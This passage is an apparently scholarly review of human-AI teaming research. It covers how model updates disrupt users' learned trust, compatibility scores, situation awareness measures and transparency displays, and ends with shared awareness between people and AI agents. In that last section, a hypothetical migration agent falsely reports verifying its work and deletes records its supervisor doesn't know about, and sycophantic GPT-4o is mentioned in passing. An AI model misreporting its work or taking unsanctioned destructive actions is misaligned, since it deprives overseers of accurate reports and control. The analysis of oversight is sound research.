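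Experiments support the claim that updates disrupt users, but the claim that opacity slows their recovery is a conjecture. The difference between understanding a mechanism and knowing when it fails also complicates this conjecture. A doctor who learns that a system's advice on patients over 75 has changed knows what to check, even if she doesn't know why it changed. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) no longer require users to be able to explain the mechanism, only to understand enough to identify the difference and act on it appropriately. They also extend the idea from models to data processing, decision thresholds and interfaces, which the Claude Code case suggests was necessary.

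A critic could object that consultants also change their minds, and that this isn't treated as update opacity. Hatherley replies that a consultant can answer questions about why her advice has changed, that small changes in what she knows rarely alter her judgement dramatically, and that she affects fewer decisions than a widely used system. This argument works less well for clinical guidelines, which also change, affect very many patients and can't answer questions. He accepts that guidelines can cause the same trouble, and mentions the confusion among doctors when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a revised guideline has a date and a new text that doctors can compare with the old one, while a retrained model can look exactly like its predecessor.

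### How a better system can make a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure how well an update preserves what users have learned. Their compatibility score is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. A more accurate system can still score badly. In one example, a doctor uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital, and has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, which she is less likely to catch.

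Some invented numbers show what this does to a team. Of 100 cases, version 1 is right on 80. The user knows which ones, accepts the system's answer on those, and does the other 20 herself with 70% accuracy. The team gets

80 + 0.7 × 20 = 94 cases right.

Version 2 is right on 85 cases, but on only 70 of the original 80, so its compatibility is 70/80 = 0.875. The other 15 come from the cases she has been doing herself. If she carries on as before, she accepts ten wrong answers and ignores the system where it has improved:

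70 + 0.7 × 20 = 84.

Once she has learned the new boundary, she accepts the 85 correct answers and does the remaining 15 cases herself:

85 + 0.7 × 15 = 95.5.

The update gains her 1.5 cases per hundred in the long run but loses her 10 per hundred until she adjusts. If she takes 100 cases to notice, she needs about 670 more to make up the loss. If the developer releases a similar update before then, she would have been better off keeping version 1. The calculation is pessimistic in some ways, since few people know a boundary perfectly to begin with, and most would start to adjust after one or two bad surprises.

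*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter report of the same research, describes a test in which the researchers updated Marvin, the simulated AI in the factory game, after round 75 of 150. The update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the boundary stayed the same. For a second group, it changed without introducing new errors, for example from failing on blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. For a third group, it changed in a way that introduced new errors. The two compatible updates improved the team's score. The incompatible update lowered it below the score of teams whose Marvin was never updated, because players had to learn the boundary again.

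The payoffs in this game made any other result unlikely. Marvin's extra accuracy was worth at most 15 cents over the last 75 rounds (75 rounds × 5% × 4 cents), even to a player who knew the boundary perfectly, while accepting a single wrong judgement cost 16 cents. The incompatible update might have paid off over a much longer game. The experiment shows that relearning causes losses, which depend on how bad a mistake is and how soon the next update comes.

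Ordinary training does nothing to stop an updated classifier from making errors that the old one didn't. The researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance improved every time, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new classifier got 60% of the cases wrong that the old one had got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so routine retraining may produce higher compatibility scores.

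Their remedy is to change what the training algorithm minimises. Normally it minimises a loss *L*, which grows as the model's predictions get worse. They add a second term, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λD

*D* equals the new version's loss on each example that the old version got right, and zero on every other example. This multiplies the penalty for poor predictions by 1 + λ wherever users could previously rely on the system. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and developers can raise it to increase compatibility. In the three tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, and further gains reduced it more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs worked less well, because it also moved the new model's probabilities towards those of a less accurate model.

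### How people adapt to changed language models

The factory game gave players a clear signal after every choice, which users of language models rarely get. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 people who used a free ChatGPT interface in 2023 and 2024, separating what people asked for from how they phrased it. Most users settled into a way of phrasing requests within three to five sessions and kept to it whatever the task. The researchers doubt that users keep getting better at using such systems. A chatbot gives a plausible reply to almost any request, so people get little sign that another approach would have worked better.

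A new AI model seems to interrupt the habit. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, phrasing had become almost uniform by the end of their time with the old model, but became about as varied as a typical newcomer's when they switched. These people had chosen to try GPT-4 and knew they were using it, whereas users get no such cue from a silent update. Another limitation is that the study measured wording, which people can change without changing what they believe about the answers.

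Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this adjustment improves results. They gave 1,893 people at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator, either DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3, without telling them which. People with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies. When the researchers ran the descriptions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got only 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people with DALL-E 3 writing different descriptions. When a language model rewrote the descriptions automatically, the improvement shrank by 58%.

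Someone who gets a better model but keeps her old habits may miss about half of the benefit. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the experiment switched models, so nobody had old habits to overcome. Participants could also see the target picture beside each attempt, which probably explains how they adapted without knowing which model they were using. Someone asking for legal advice has no such target to compare the answer with.

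When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, users complained about losing what they had learned. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest that followed. About 13% concerned practical dependence on the old model. People described learning its quirks, working out how to prompt it and building their work around its outputs, all of which the change made useless. About 27% expressed personal attachment, which is a different kind of loss. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who protest in public are unlikely to be typical. OpenAI restored the model within days. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), it later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to the new model.

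None of these studies surveyed the same people before and after an update about when they expected a language model to be wrong. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matches reviews of the companion app Character AI to the version available at the time, but doesn't follow individual users either. The best evidence on how people's understanding of error boundaries goes out of date still comes from a game involving blue squares rather than from language models.

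### Telling users what changed

Feature importance, saliency maps and other common explanations describe the current version of a model, so they can't show a user what an update changed. Hatherley suggests "bi-factual" explanations, which compare two actual outputs. For example, one could explain why the current version diagnosed one condition in a patient when the previous version diagnosed another in a similar patient. Few researchers have worked on these explanations. Like most explanations of neural networks, they would probably only approximate the model's reasoning and could make people overconfident.

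Hatherley also suggests an "update card" that lists new performance figures and changes in the training data and error boundary. A card is easier to produce than a bi-factual explanation, and the entry on the error boundary is probably the most useful thing a developer could tell a user. But he doubts that developers could keep cards current for a system that changes every other day, and thinks the cards may be too general to help with a particular case.

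Ferrario and Hatherley try to reduce the number of update notices by announcing only the changes that matter. In their example, a system advises emergency doctors whether to treat stroke patients on site or transfer them. New scanner software changes the images, so the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors would see a banner on the screen stating that "transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". They could click for details, and auditors would have access to a full record.

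To decide when to show a banner, the provider measures the system at deployment (*t₀*) and after each update (*tᵢ*), and discloses the update if the difference exceeds a threshold:

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here *m* is a list of measurements such as accuracy and robustness, and Δ could be the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The rule is meant for updates that don't legally require a new assessment. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

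The rule can only detect changes in what the provider measures. In the stroke example, overall accuracy hardly moved, so a list without a separate entry for elderly patients might never trigger the banner. Comparing every update with the original deployment is also a problem, because once the system has changed enough, even a trivial update will trigger a notice, and a doctor who joined last month never used the original version. Comparing with the last version that users were told about would fix most of this. Nobody has yet tested whether such banners help doctors make better decisions.

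### Retraining users and updating less often

A course that teaches people where a system fails goes out of date with the next update, and repeating the course each time isn't realistic. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* points out that experts have limited time, that one update can change many cases, and that developers often can't summarise the differences in terms people understand.

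Training can still teach things that remain useful across versions, such as the fact that the system changes and how to check it afterwards. A radiologist could keep 20 old cases that the system used to get right and run them again after every update. In the worked example, where an eighth of the trusted cases now fail, a random 20 would include at least one failure more than nine times in ten. She would then know that the system had changed, but not by how much. The check is much weaker against rare errors. If one trusted case in a hundred now fails, she would see no failures about four times in five.

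Updating less often gives people time to make up for what they lose while relearning the system. But the system also fits the world less well as time passes, and updating less often would have been the wrong policy for the sycophantic GPT-4o. Letting people choose when to move to a new version, within limits, seems better for those whose work depends on the old one. For high-stakes decisions, Hatherley leans towards the more drastic option of using simple models, such as short decision trees, whose reasoning users can follow. Two versions of a short rule are easy to compare. This option is only practical where a simple model performs well enough, which rules out most of what people use language models for.

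### Does compatibility preserve old limits?

Compatible updates require the least adjustment from users, but they can limit how much a system improves. Suppose the developer in the worked example could avoid new errors only by accepting 83 correct cases out of 100 instead of 85. The user would lose nothing on the day of the update, and once she had learned the new boundary the team would get 83 + 0.7 × 17 = 94.9 cases right, compared with 95.5 for the incompatible version. If she needed 100 cases to adjust to either update, the incompatible one would take about 1,700 further cases to overtake the compatible one in total correct cases. A busy hospital department might handle that many in months, and after that the compatible update would be the worse choice for as long as the version stayed in use.

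Calculating the score also requires knowing which answers were right. Doctors have no universally agreed definition of sepsis, for example, so a developer who trains a sepsis model for compatibility may preserve old judgements that were never clearly correct. When a language model drafts a letter, there may be no single right answer to preserve.

Even a fully compatible update leaves the user with something to learn. If version 2 kept all 80 of the old successes and added five more, a user who kept doing the same 20 cases herself would still score 94. No new error would prompt her to reconsider, and she might never find out that the system had improved. Developers therefore still have to tell users what the system can now do. How much accuracy to give up for compatibility depends on how much harm a mistake does and how quickly people notice it. In stroke triage, a new error can harm a patient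 before anyone has learned to expect it. With an image generator, the user sees a bad picture at once and tries again, so developers have much less reason to keep the old version's limits for compatibility.

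## Situation awareness: what users know about what the AI is doing now

A driver can have an accurate mental model of lane-keeping and still not know that there are roadworks ahead. To know that, she needs situation awareness. Endsley's definition, the most widely used, has three levels. At level 1, a person perceives the relevant elements of the situation. At level 2 she comprehends what they mean, and at level 3 she projects what will happen to them in the near future. An air traffic controller is at level 1 when she reads on her screen that one aircraft is climbing through 9,000 feet and another is flying level at 10,000. She reaches level 2 when she understands that their paths cross, and level 3 when she expects them to come dangerously close within a minute. Each level builds on the one before, so a controller who misreads an altitude will probably get the other two levels wrong too.

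Researchers use goal-directed task analysis to work out which elements are relevant to a person's goals. Adding other information to a display can easily reduce awareness by making the number the person needs harder to find.

When an AI system does part of the work, the user also needs to be aware of what the system is doing. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, point out that this is only part of what the user needs to know. For example, an air traffic controller could know exactly what a computer aid is recommending but not know that a storm is about to close the runway.

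The National Academies committee thinks that newer AI systems also change which facts situation awareness includes. With older automation, the division of labour between person and machine hardly changed, so people could learn it once and keep it in their mental models. If a system takes on tasks and hands them back as conditions change, the person has to keep track of who is currently doing what. Endsley's definition still covers this, because it doesn't list the relevant elements. But a questionnaire written for an older autopilot would leave out some of the questions that now matter most.

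### Testing awareness by freezing the task

People can't reliably judge their own awareness, so in 1988 Endsley proposed an objective test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

1. Researchers list what a person needs to know for her task at each of the three levels, and turn the list into factual questions.
2. She does a realistic version of the task in a simulator.
3. At a random moment, the researchers freeze the simulation and blank the screens, so that she can neither prepare for the moment nor look up the answers.
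4. She answers some of the questions, for example about the altitude of one aircraft relative to another.
5. The researchers restart the simulation and freeze it again later.
6. They score her answers against the true state of the simulation at each freeze.

The scoring only works if the researchers know the right answers. This is usually easy in a simulator, because the computer records every aircraft's position. Researchers can also find out fairly easily what a learned system will do next, by letting the simulation run on or by giving the system a different input and seeing what it does. If its behaviour is partly random, they can run it many times and compare people's predictions with how often each outcome occurs.

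Level 2 questions about the AI itself are much harder to score. To mark an answer to "Why did the system flag this image?", researchers need to know the actual reason, and for a neural network nobody has a record of it. They could take the answer from a saliency map or another XAI method, but then a high score might only mean that the person had read the explanation, whether or not it was accurate. The test assumes that researchers know the correct answer, which was true for older automation but isn't for learning systems. The definition of situation awareness doesn't depend on this assumption, because a person can understand or misunderstand a system's reasons even when nobody can grade her answer.

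### Feeling informed

Some researchers instead measure how informed people feel. *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks* (Schrills, 2025) proposes the concept of "subjective information processing awareness", a user's experience that a system enables her to perceive, understand and predict how it processes information. In the questionnaire, users rate their agreement with six statements on a six-point scale. Each of Endsley's levels has two statements, such as "It was understandable to me how the collected information led to the result."

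Schrills treats the concept as a form of situation awareness that covers only the machine's information processing. It also differs from a mental model, because it can change from one case to the next without the user learning anything. A doctor might give a system a high score for one patient, when it displays the measurements it used, and a low score for the next, when it doesn't.

Users who rate their own awareness highly don't necessarily know more. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people felt much better informed by one display for a robot's eyes than by another, with average ratings of 4.9 and 3.4. These ratings don't show whether they could have answered more questions about the robot, and Schrills acknowledges that perceived and actual awareness often correlate poorly. The feeling is still worth measuring because people act on what they think they know, and those who feel well informed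 may stop checking. But it would be a mistake to substitute these ratings for SAGAT when nobody can determine the correct answers to its questions.

### Information about now and information about why

The National Academies committee distinguishes real-time display transparency, which supports situation awareness, from backward-looking explanations, which mainly improve users' mental models. Endsley makes the same distinction in the webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, describing transparency as "current and prospective" and explainable AI as "primarily retrospective".

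The committee allows that an explanation may sometimes arrive with a recommendation, or even before it, because the designers expected the user to ask. Such an explanation is still "backward-looking", since it comes after the system's decision. But the user hasn't yet made her own decision, so the explanation can change it.

Counterfactual explanations are harder to fit in. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan applicant and explains that it would have approved her if she had earned £2,000 a year more. The explanation follows the decision and helps to account for it, so it seems to look backward. But it describes a case that hasn't happened. If she is about to start a better-paid job and apply again, she can use it as a forecast. A loan officer who reads dozens of these explanations will use them differently, to build up a general picture of where the system draws the line. The same sentence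 serves awareness for the applicant and a mental model for the officer. (The forecast is only good until the bank retrains the system.)

Users can also learn from a real-time display how an AI tends to behave. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers commented aloud while watching two computer agents direct simulated traffic. The screen showed which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant. One agent, called Hawk, treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a concern, and a controller objected that the catch-up speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The display showed the current situation, but controllers could also learn from it that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups, and remember this the next time they worked with it. The sessions were informal and don't show whether the controllers would have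 supervised Hawk any better as a result.

So the timing, content and use of information don't always correspond. The distinction between transparency and explanation holds up best when it is based on use. Some information helps a person deal with the current situation, and some helps her understand the system in general. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) drops timing and proposes that transparency discloses information while explanation clarifies it. A rescue robot is then transparent if it shows where it is heading, and it explains itself if it adds why. This definition is tidier and clearly counts a counterfactual as an explanation, but it loses the older distinction's practical advice about what to show someone who has to act within seconds.

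### Two frameworks built on the three levels

Two frameworks turn Endsley's levels into advice for designers. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out the SAT model for people who supervise robots and planning software in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Sanneman and Shah's framework, SAFE-AI, covers these systems and ones that don't plan, such as image classifiers.

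| Level | SAT: what the display shows about the agent | SAFE-AI: what the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | What the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Why it did this, including its goals |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chances of success and uncertainty | What it will do next, what it would do in another case, and what would have to change for a different outcome |

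Chen and colleagues give examples of level 2 displays that contain no written explanation. Suppose an agent recommends sending a drone that isn't the closest to the target. Designers can draw each vehicle's icon larger the sooner it would arrive, and fainter the less suitable its equipment is. The operator sees a large, faint icon and understands at a glance why the agent passed over that vehicle. She gets this information about the agent's reasons while she is deciding.

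Endsley treats awareness as the cumulative result of all three levels. Chen and colleagues don't think a display always needs all three, because an operator in a hurry may only need the proposed action and its likely outcome. The two claims are compatible because Endsley describes what a person knows, while their SAT model describes what a screen shows, and an experienced operator may be able to supply the reasons a screen leaves out. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) also distinguishes a system's transparency from the user's awareness, and notes that people in very familiar tasks can infer what an agent intends from minimal cues.

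The frameworks disagree about which level an agent's goals belong to. Chen and colleagues' SAT puts them at level 1, as basic facts about the agent. Sanneman and Shah's SAFE-AI puts them at level 2, because a goal can explain the agent's actions, and *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* does the same. Both placements are reasonable. "The drone is looking for survivors" states the drone's task and also explains why it is flying low. The choice affects how to interpret experiments. If researchers compare a level 1 display with one that adds level 2, both displays show the goal under SAT, but only the second does under SAFE-AI. A benefit from knowing the goal would therefore show up only in the SAFE-AI experiment.

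Learned systems pose a further problem that neither placement solves. If programmers write an agent's goal into its code, the display can read it from there. But developers who train an agent by rewarding it may not know what goal it learned, even though they know what they rewarded. A display that states the intended goal could therefore be wrong about what the agent is pursuing.

SAFE-AI places counterfactuals at level 3, whereas the SAT model doesn't include them. Sanneman and Shah have two kinds of prediction in mind. A user may work backwards from an outcome she wants to the input that would produce it, as the loan applicant does, or forwards from a change to its effect, such as what would happen to a robot's plan if she barred the robot from a room. In both cases she learns how much would have to change, which a list of the most important factors doesn't show.

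Level 3 is broader in SAFE-AI than in Endsley's definition. Endsley's level 3 concerns what will happen soon, while SAFE-AI's also includes counterfactuals, which may concern cases that never arise. A 52-year-old applicant who learns that she would have got the loan at the age of 30 has learned something about the system, but it doesn't help her project what will happen. Counterfactuals belong to situation awareness when the change they describe could happen or the user could bring it about. The rest fit better under mental models.

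### The engineer, the scientist and the rover

Sanneman and Shah illustrate their framework with a rover that searches another planet for water, which is more likely to occur near certain types of rock. The rover follows a learned exploration policy and identifies rocks with a camera and a trained classifier. It has limited power and can't cross some terrain. An engineer monitors the rover's health, a scientist monitors its experiments, and either of them can request a new action.

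The scientist and the engineer both need to know which experiments the rover will do. The scientist may also want to know which features of a rock led the classifier to label it as it did, while the engineer cares about the battery. A designer who starts from the agent, as SAT does, could easily show everything to both of them. Sanneman and Shah would start with a SAT display, cut it down for each person, and add what SAT leaves out, such as information about the rock classifier.

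They also suggest SAGAT questions that researchers could ask the engineer after freezing a simulated drive between two sites.

- What is the current battery level? (level 1)
- How much power does the rover need to reach the next site? (level 2)
- Does it have enough battery to get there and carry out the experiment? (level 3)

Suppose that the battery is at 60%, the drive will use 35% and the experiment will use 30%. An engineer who knows the first two figures but forgets the experiment would think that the rover has plenty of power, when it would fall 5% short. A skilled engineer could do this sum herself, but Sanneman and Shah recommend displaying level 3 information directly where the calculation is too long or complicated to do in the time available.

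All three questions have definite answers because they are about power, and they would be the same if programmers had written the rover's rules by hand. A much harder question to ask the engineer is why the rover drove to this group of rocks instead of a nearer one. The rover learned its policy, so the people who write the answer key may not know either.

### Whether transparent displays help

Mercado and colleagues tested the three SAT levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants commanded a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. Everyone did eight missions with level 1 information, eight with reasoning added, and eight with uncertainty added as well. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as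 the commander's intent, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

According to the National Academies report, participants correctly accepted the agent's advice 11% more often and correctly rejected it 12% more often when the researchers added the agent's reasoning. When they added uncertainty, correct acceptance rose by only another 2%, but correct rejection rose by 14%. Participants' response times and workload didn't increase.

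This is good evidence that the displays improved decisions, but weaker evidence about situation awareness, because the researchers measured performance, trust, workload and usability, not what people knew. Awareness is a plausible explanation of the improvement, particularly for the rejections, because an operator who can see what the agent took into account can also see what it missed.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used a computer aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid worked perfectly for several blocks of trials and then gave advice that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an ordinary radar screen, which shows the traffic from above and makes altitude hard to judge. The other half also had a side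 view that showed altitudes directly. Participants with the side view had higher SAGAT scores. They did slightly better than the others in routine conditions and much better when the aid failed for the first time.

The side view showed the traffic that the aid was working on, but not how the aid reached its recommendations. Controllers could use it to check the advice against the facts. Wickens counts such a clear picture of the raw data that automation is processing as transparency. This kind of transparency is attractive for learned systems because designers can accurately display a neural network's inputs even when nobody can explain its reasoning.

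*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), reports a similar benefit. People recruited online decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a computer that in one version of the study was right only 60% of the time. Some first saw the satellite positions, the weather and the angle of entry. These people made better decisions, both before and after they saw the advice. They were also better at working out when the computer was wrong, so they learned more about its error boundary without any explanation of its algorithm. The paper presents this as a benefit of showing the context first. But the comparison group never saw the context, so the experiment shows only that the information helped, not whether the order mattered.

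The wider research mostly finds that transparency helps, but results differ on which information produces the benefit. According to the National Academies report, Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of automation transparency and found significant support for its ability to offset the out-of-the-loop problem, although the studies varied widely in what they displayed. A review by DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, includes conflicting findings. In one experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. In another, trust rose when the display included the agent's reasoning, and adding uncertainty had no further effect. Uncertainty information raised usability ratings in Mercado's study and lowered them in another. Findings are also mixed on whether it adds to workload.

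Some of this disagreement probably arises because the levels group together different kinds of information. "Level 3" can mean a forecast, a probability of success or a warning about missing data, and there is no reason to expect these to have the same effect. The National Academies committee lists uncertainty at every level: the data may be unreliable, the system may have misinterpreted them, and its forecast may be wrong. An operator would respond to each differently. For example, she might look for another sensor if the data are unreliable, or prepare a second plan if the forecast may be wrong.

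### Building a house with a robot

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) most directly tests explanations as a source of awareness. A person and a simulated robot had to complete a house made of 89 objects in the video game Minecraft. The robot could collect materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build. The robot chose its actions with two small decision trees. One estimated what the person was doing, and the other used that estimate to decide what the robot should do next.

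The researchers compared three conditions. In one, people saw only the game and the robot's view of it. In another, they also saw a short status text with the trees' outputs. In the third, they saw the trees themselves, with the branches currently in use highlighted.

They ran separate studies of awareness and performance because freezing a task can distract people and affect their performance. Opinions differ about how serious this problem is, since Sanneman and Shah cite work by Endsley that found SAGAT less intrusive than other measures. In the awareness study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each condition, and the researchers stopped it every two minutes to ask multiple-choice questions about all three levels.

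Neither explanation improved level 1 scores, apparently because the two views of the game gave people all they needed to say where things were and what was happening. Both explanations improved level 2 scores, which covered what the robot could do and what its decisions depended on. Only the decision tree improved level 3 scores, which covered the robot's next action and what it would do in different circumstances.

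The level 2 result is less impressive than it looks because some of the questions were about which features the robot's policy considered, and the tree displayed those features. Correct answers to these questions showed that people had read and remembered the screen, which is useful to know about a display but is a fairly low standard for comprehension. The level 3 result is more interesting because people had to apply the tree to a new case. The test was probably easier than real work, since participants watched instead of playing and could learn to expect a freeze every two minutes, whereas SAGAT normally freezes the task at random moments.

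In the performance study, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house once alone and then once in each condition. Their times alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished significantly faster with the status text than with no explanation. They didn't finish faster with the decision tree, although it had produced the best awareness scores in the other study. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower with both of the robot's trees than with only the one for its own actions.

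Paleja and colleagues think that the experts lost more by paying attention to the explanations than they gained from them. An experienced player could probably guess what a helpful robot would do next, and reading the explanations took time away from building. This interpretation fits the results, but the researchers divided people into experts and novices after seeing the data, and the groups are small. They also didn't measure awareness in the performance study. Busy players may have ignored the tree and so missed the extra awareness that viewers got from it.

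The players' opinions didn't match their performance. Both experts and novices rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation. The robot was the same each time, though the researchers had told the players there were three different ones.

The researchers wrote the robot's decision trees by hand, instead of having it learn a policy, and adjusted them in a pilot study until the robot was highly cooperative. The tree on the screen was therefore a completely accurate account of how the robot made decisions. No current method can provide this for a large neural network. If an explanation this accurate doesn't reliably help people, an approximate one is unlikely to do better in the same task.

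### What higher awareness buys

The National Academies report cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This makes the concept hard to dismiss, but a count of positive results doesn't show how many studies found no link. Wickens reports that across studies of automation, people lose awareness and handle failures worse as the machine takes over more of the work. He describes the loss of awareness as weak but statistically significant, and warns that its correlation with poor handling of failures doesn't prove that one causes the other.

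The experiments are easier to reconcile if awareness mainly helps people catch mistakes. When Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty to the display, nearly all of the improvement was in rejecting bad advice. In the air traffic experiment, the side view made a small difference while the aid was working and a large one when it failed. The Minecraft robot was designed to cooperate, so people had few mistakes to catch. Reading about the robot took effort and helped them little, except for novices with a one-line status text, which took almost no effort to read. On this view, a display that improves awareness is most useful where the system is sometimes wrong and the person can do something about it. Where the system is nearly always right, the display may slow people down for a long time before it helps them catch a mistake, although in air traffic control catching one may be enough to justify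 it.

Situation awareness also doesn't give users the ability to act. Sanneman and Shah describe it as necessary but not sufficient for good team performance. A supervisor who sees exactly what is going wrong may have lost the manual skill to fix it, as Bainbridge feared, or may have only two seconds to do so.

The level of situation awareness affects how far these benefits carry over to learned systems. In the vehicle, air traffic and Mars experiments, the researchers decided when the system would be wrong, and in Minecraft they wrote its rules, so nobody had to rely on an inaccurate account of a system's reasons. With a neural network, a level 2 display of its reasons could be wrong and still look convincing. Displays of what a system is doing and what it will do next are safer, because people can compare them with what happens a few seconds later.

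## Shared situation awareness with AI agents that plan and act for themselves

Checking a forecast against events is harder when the system is an AI agent. Suppose a developer asks one to move her company's customer records to a new database. The agent plans the steps, writes and runs programs, and changes the plan when something fails, while she spends most of the day in meetings. To keep the work on course, she and the agent both need certain information, and some of it has to match.

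Human factors researchers had extended situation awareness from individuals to groups. Team awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness their job requires. The National Academies report points out that the member who needs a fact must have it, even if someone else on the team already does. Shared situation awareness is narrower. It is the degree to which members have the same awareness of what they need to know in common. For example, the developer and the agent both need to know that the old database has to stay online until Friday, but the developer doesn't need the name of every file the agent creates, and the agent doesn't need to know who is paying for the project.

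Two members can also share a mistake. If the developer and the agent both have Thursday as the date, they agree but will cut customers off a day early. A useful measure of shared situation awareness therefore has to compare each of them with the facts as well as with each other.

Teams more easily reach the same understanding of a situation if they have shared mental models, which are similar lasting beliefs about the task, the equipment and each other's roles. People build these models by training together, briefing each other and working together repeatedly. The National Academies committee notes that shared mental models are hard to measure objectively, and sees the well-developed measures of shared situation awareness as an advantage of that concept.

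### The task, the teammate and oneself

The committee thinks the human and the AI will each need an up-to-date model of the task, their teammate and themselves. In the database example, the model of the task includes the current plan and who is doing which part of it. The developer's model of the agent includes how reliable it is at this kind of job, and the agent may need to represent whether she is busy. Her model of herself might include being tired or never having used the new database software. The agent's model of itself would cover its limits, so that it could ask for help or attach a realistic confidence score to an answer.

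The committee explains in a footnote that AI "self-awareness" here means only that a system can track its own performance and capabilities, and does not imply any form of consciousness. The rest of the vocabulary can also be understood without assuming that an agent experiences anything. For example, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, define an AI's situation awareness as its encoding of cues from the task and the person, its internal model of the task and of what the person wants, and its projections of what will happen.

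Researchers can easily pause an agent mid-task, as SAGAT does with people, but finding out what it has taken into account is harder. They can read the text the agent has received, but a fact can be in that text without affecting what the agent does. If they ask the agent, it generates a new answer, which may not match what guided its last action. A better test is to change the fact and see whether the behaviour changes. If they replace "Friday" with "Monday" and the agent still shuts down an old database at the same time, the date wasn't influencing the plan.

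### Why updating might widen the gap

Lou and colleagues keep the three levels of awareness but doubt that shared awareness will keep a team aligned when one member is an AI agent. In their account, members of human teams stay aligned by comparing what they expected with what happened, discussing the differences and correcting their mental models. Each round of updating should make those models more similar. Lou and colleagues argue that this works only if the task, the teammates' behaviour and the goals are stable and bounded enough for earlier corrections to remain valid.

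They think AI agents violate this condition in three ways:

- An agent chooses its own steps and revises them as it goes, so nobody can fully predict its course of action (trajectory uncertainty).
- Its explanations and results read fluently whether or not any evidence supports them (epistemic uncertainty).
- A new model, new hidden instructions, new tools or a growing memory can change what governs its behaviour from one session to the next (regime uncertainty).

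For example, the agent moving the customer records might decide halfway through to merge duplicates. It might then report that it had verified the merge when it had only checked that a program ran without errors. After an update, it might handle duplicates differently.

Lou and colleagues conclude that repeated updating may widen the gap between person and agent. The agent can revise its plan faster than the developer can follow, and its early choices limit the later ones. Each step looks reasonable given the step before, so nothing prompts her to question the first. She responds to what the agent has produced, and the agent adapts to her feedback, so they can end up with a different version of the task from the one she started with. If what governs the agent changes, her earlier corrections may stop applying.

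The developer may also understand the task accurately and still not control it, which Lou and colleagues call "oversight decoupling". She could know exactly how many records had moved but not that the agent had started deleting the ones it couldn't convert. Lou and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure "projection congruence", or how closely a person and an AI agree on what they expect to happen and how much weight to give competing goals. A developer and an agent might agree on every fact about the migration but differ on whether finishing by Friday matters more than keeping every record.

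### Falling behind and being misinformed

Some of these problems already occur in human teams. The National Academies report discusses teams that form at short notice, with members who come and go, hardly know each other and have poorly defined goals. It treats these conditions as threats to situation awareness, but not as reasons to abandon the concept. Lou and colleagues answer that shared norms and accountability restrain human teammates in a way that they don't restrain agents. This is plausible, but it only means that agents make an existing problem harder.

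The claim that updating widens the gap also combines two problems that need different solutions. Suppose that the agent makes ten decisions between check-ins, and that at each check-in the developer discovers half of the decisions she doesn't yet know about. She is 10 behind before the first check-in, 15 before the second and 17.5 before the third. The gap *g* eventually settles where

g = 0.5g + 10, so g = 20.

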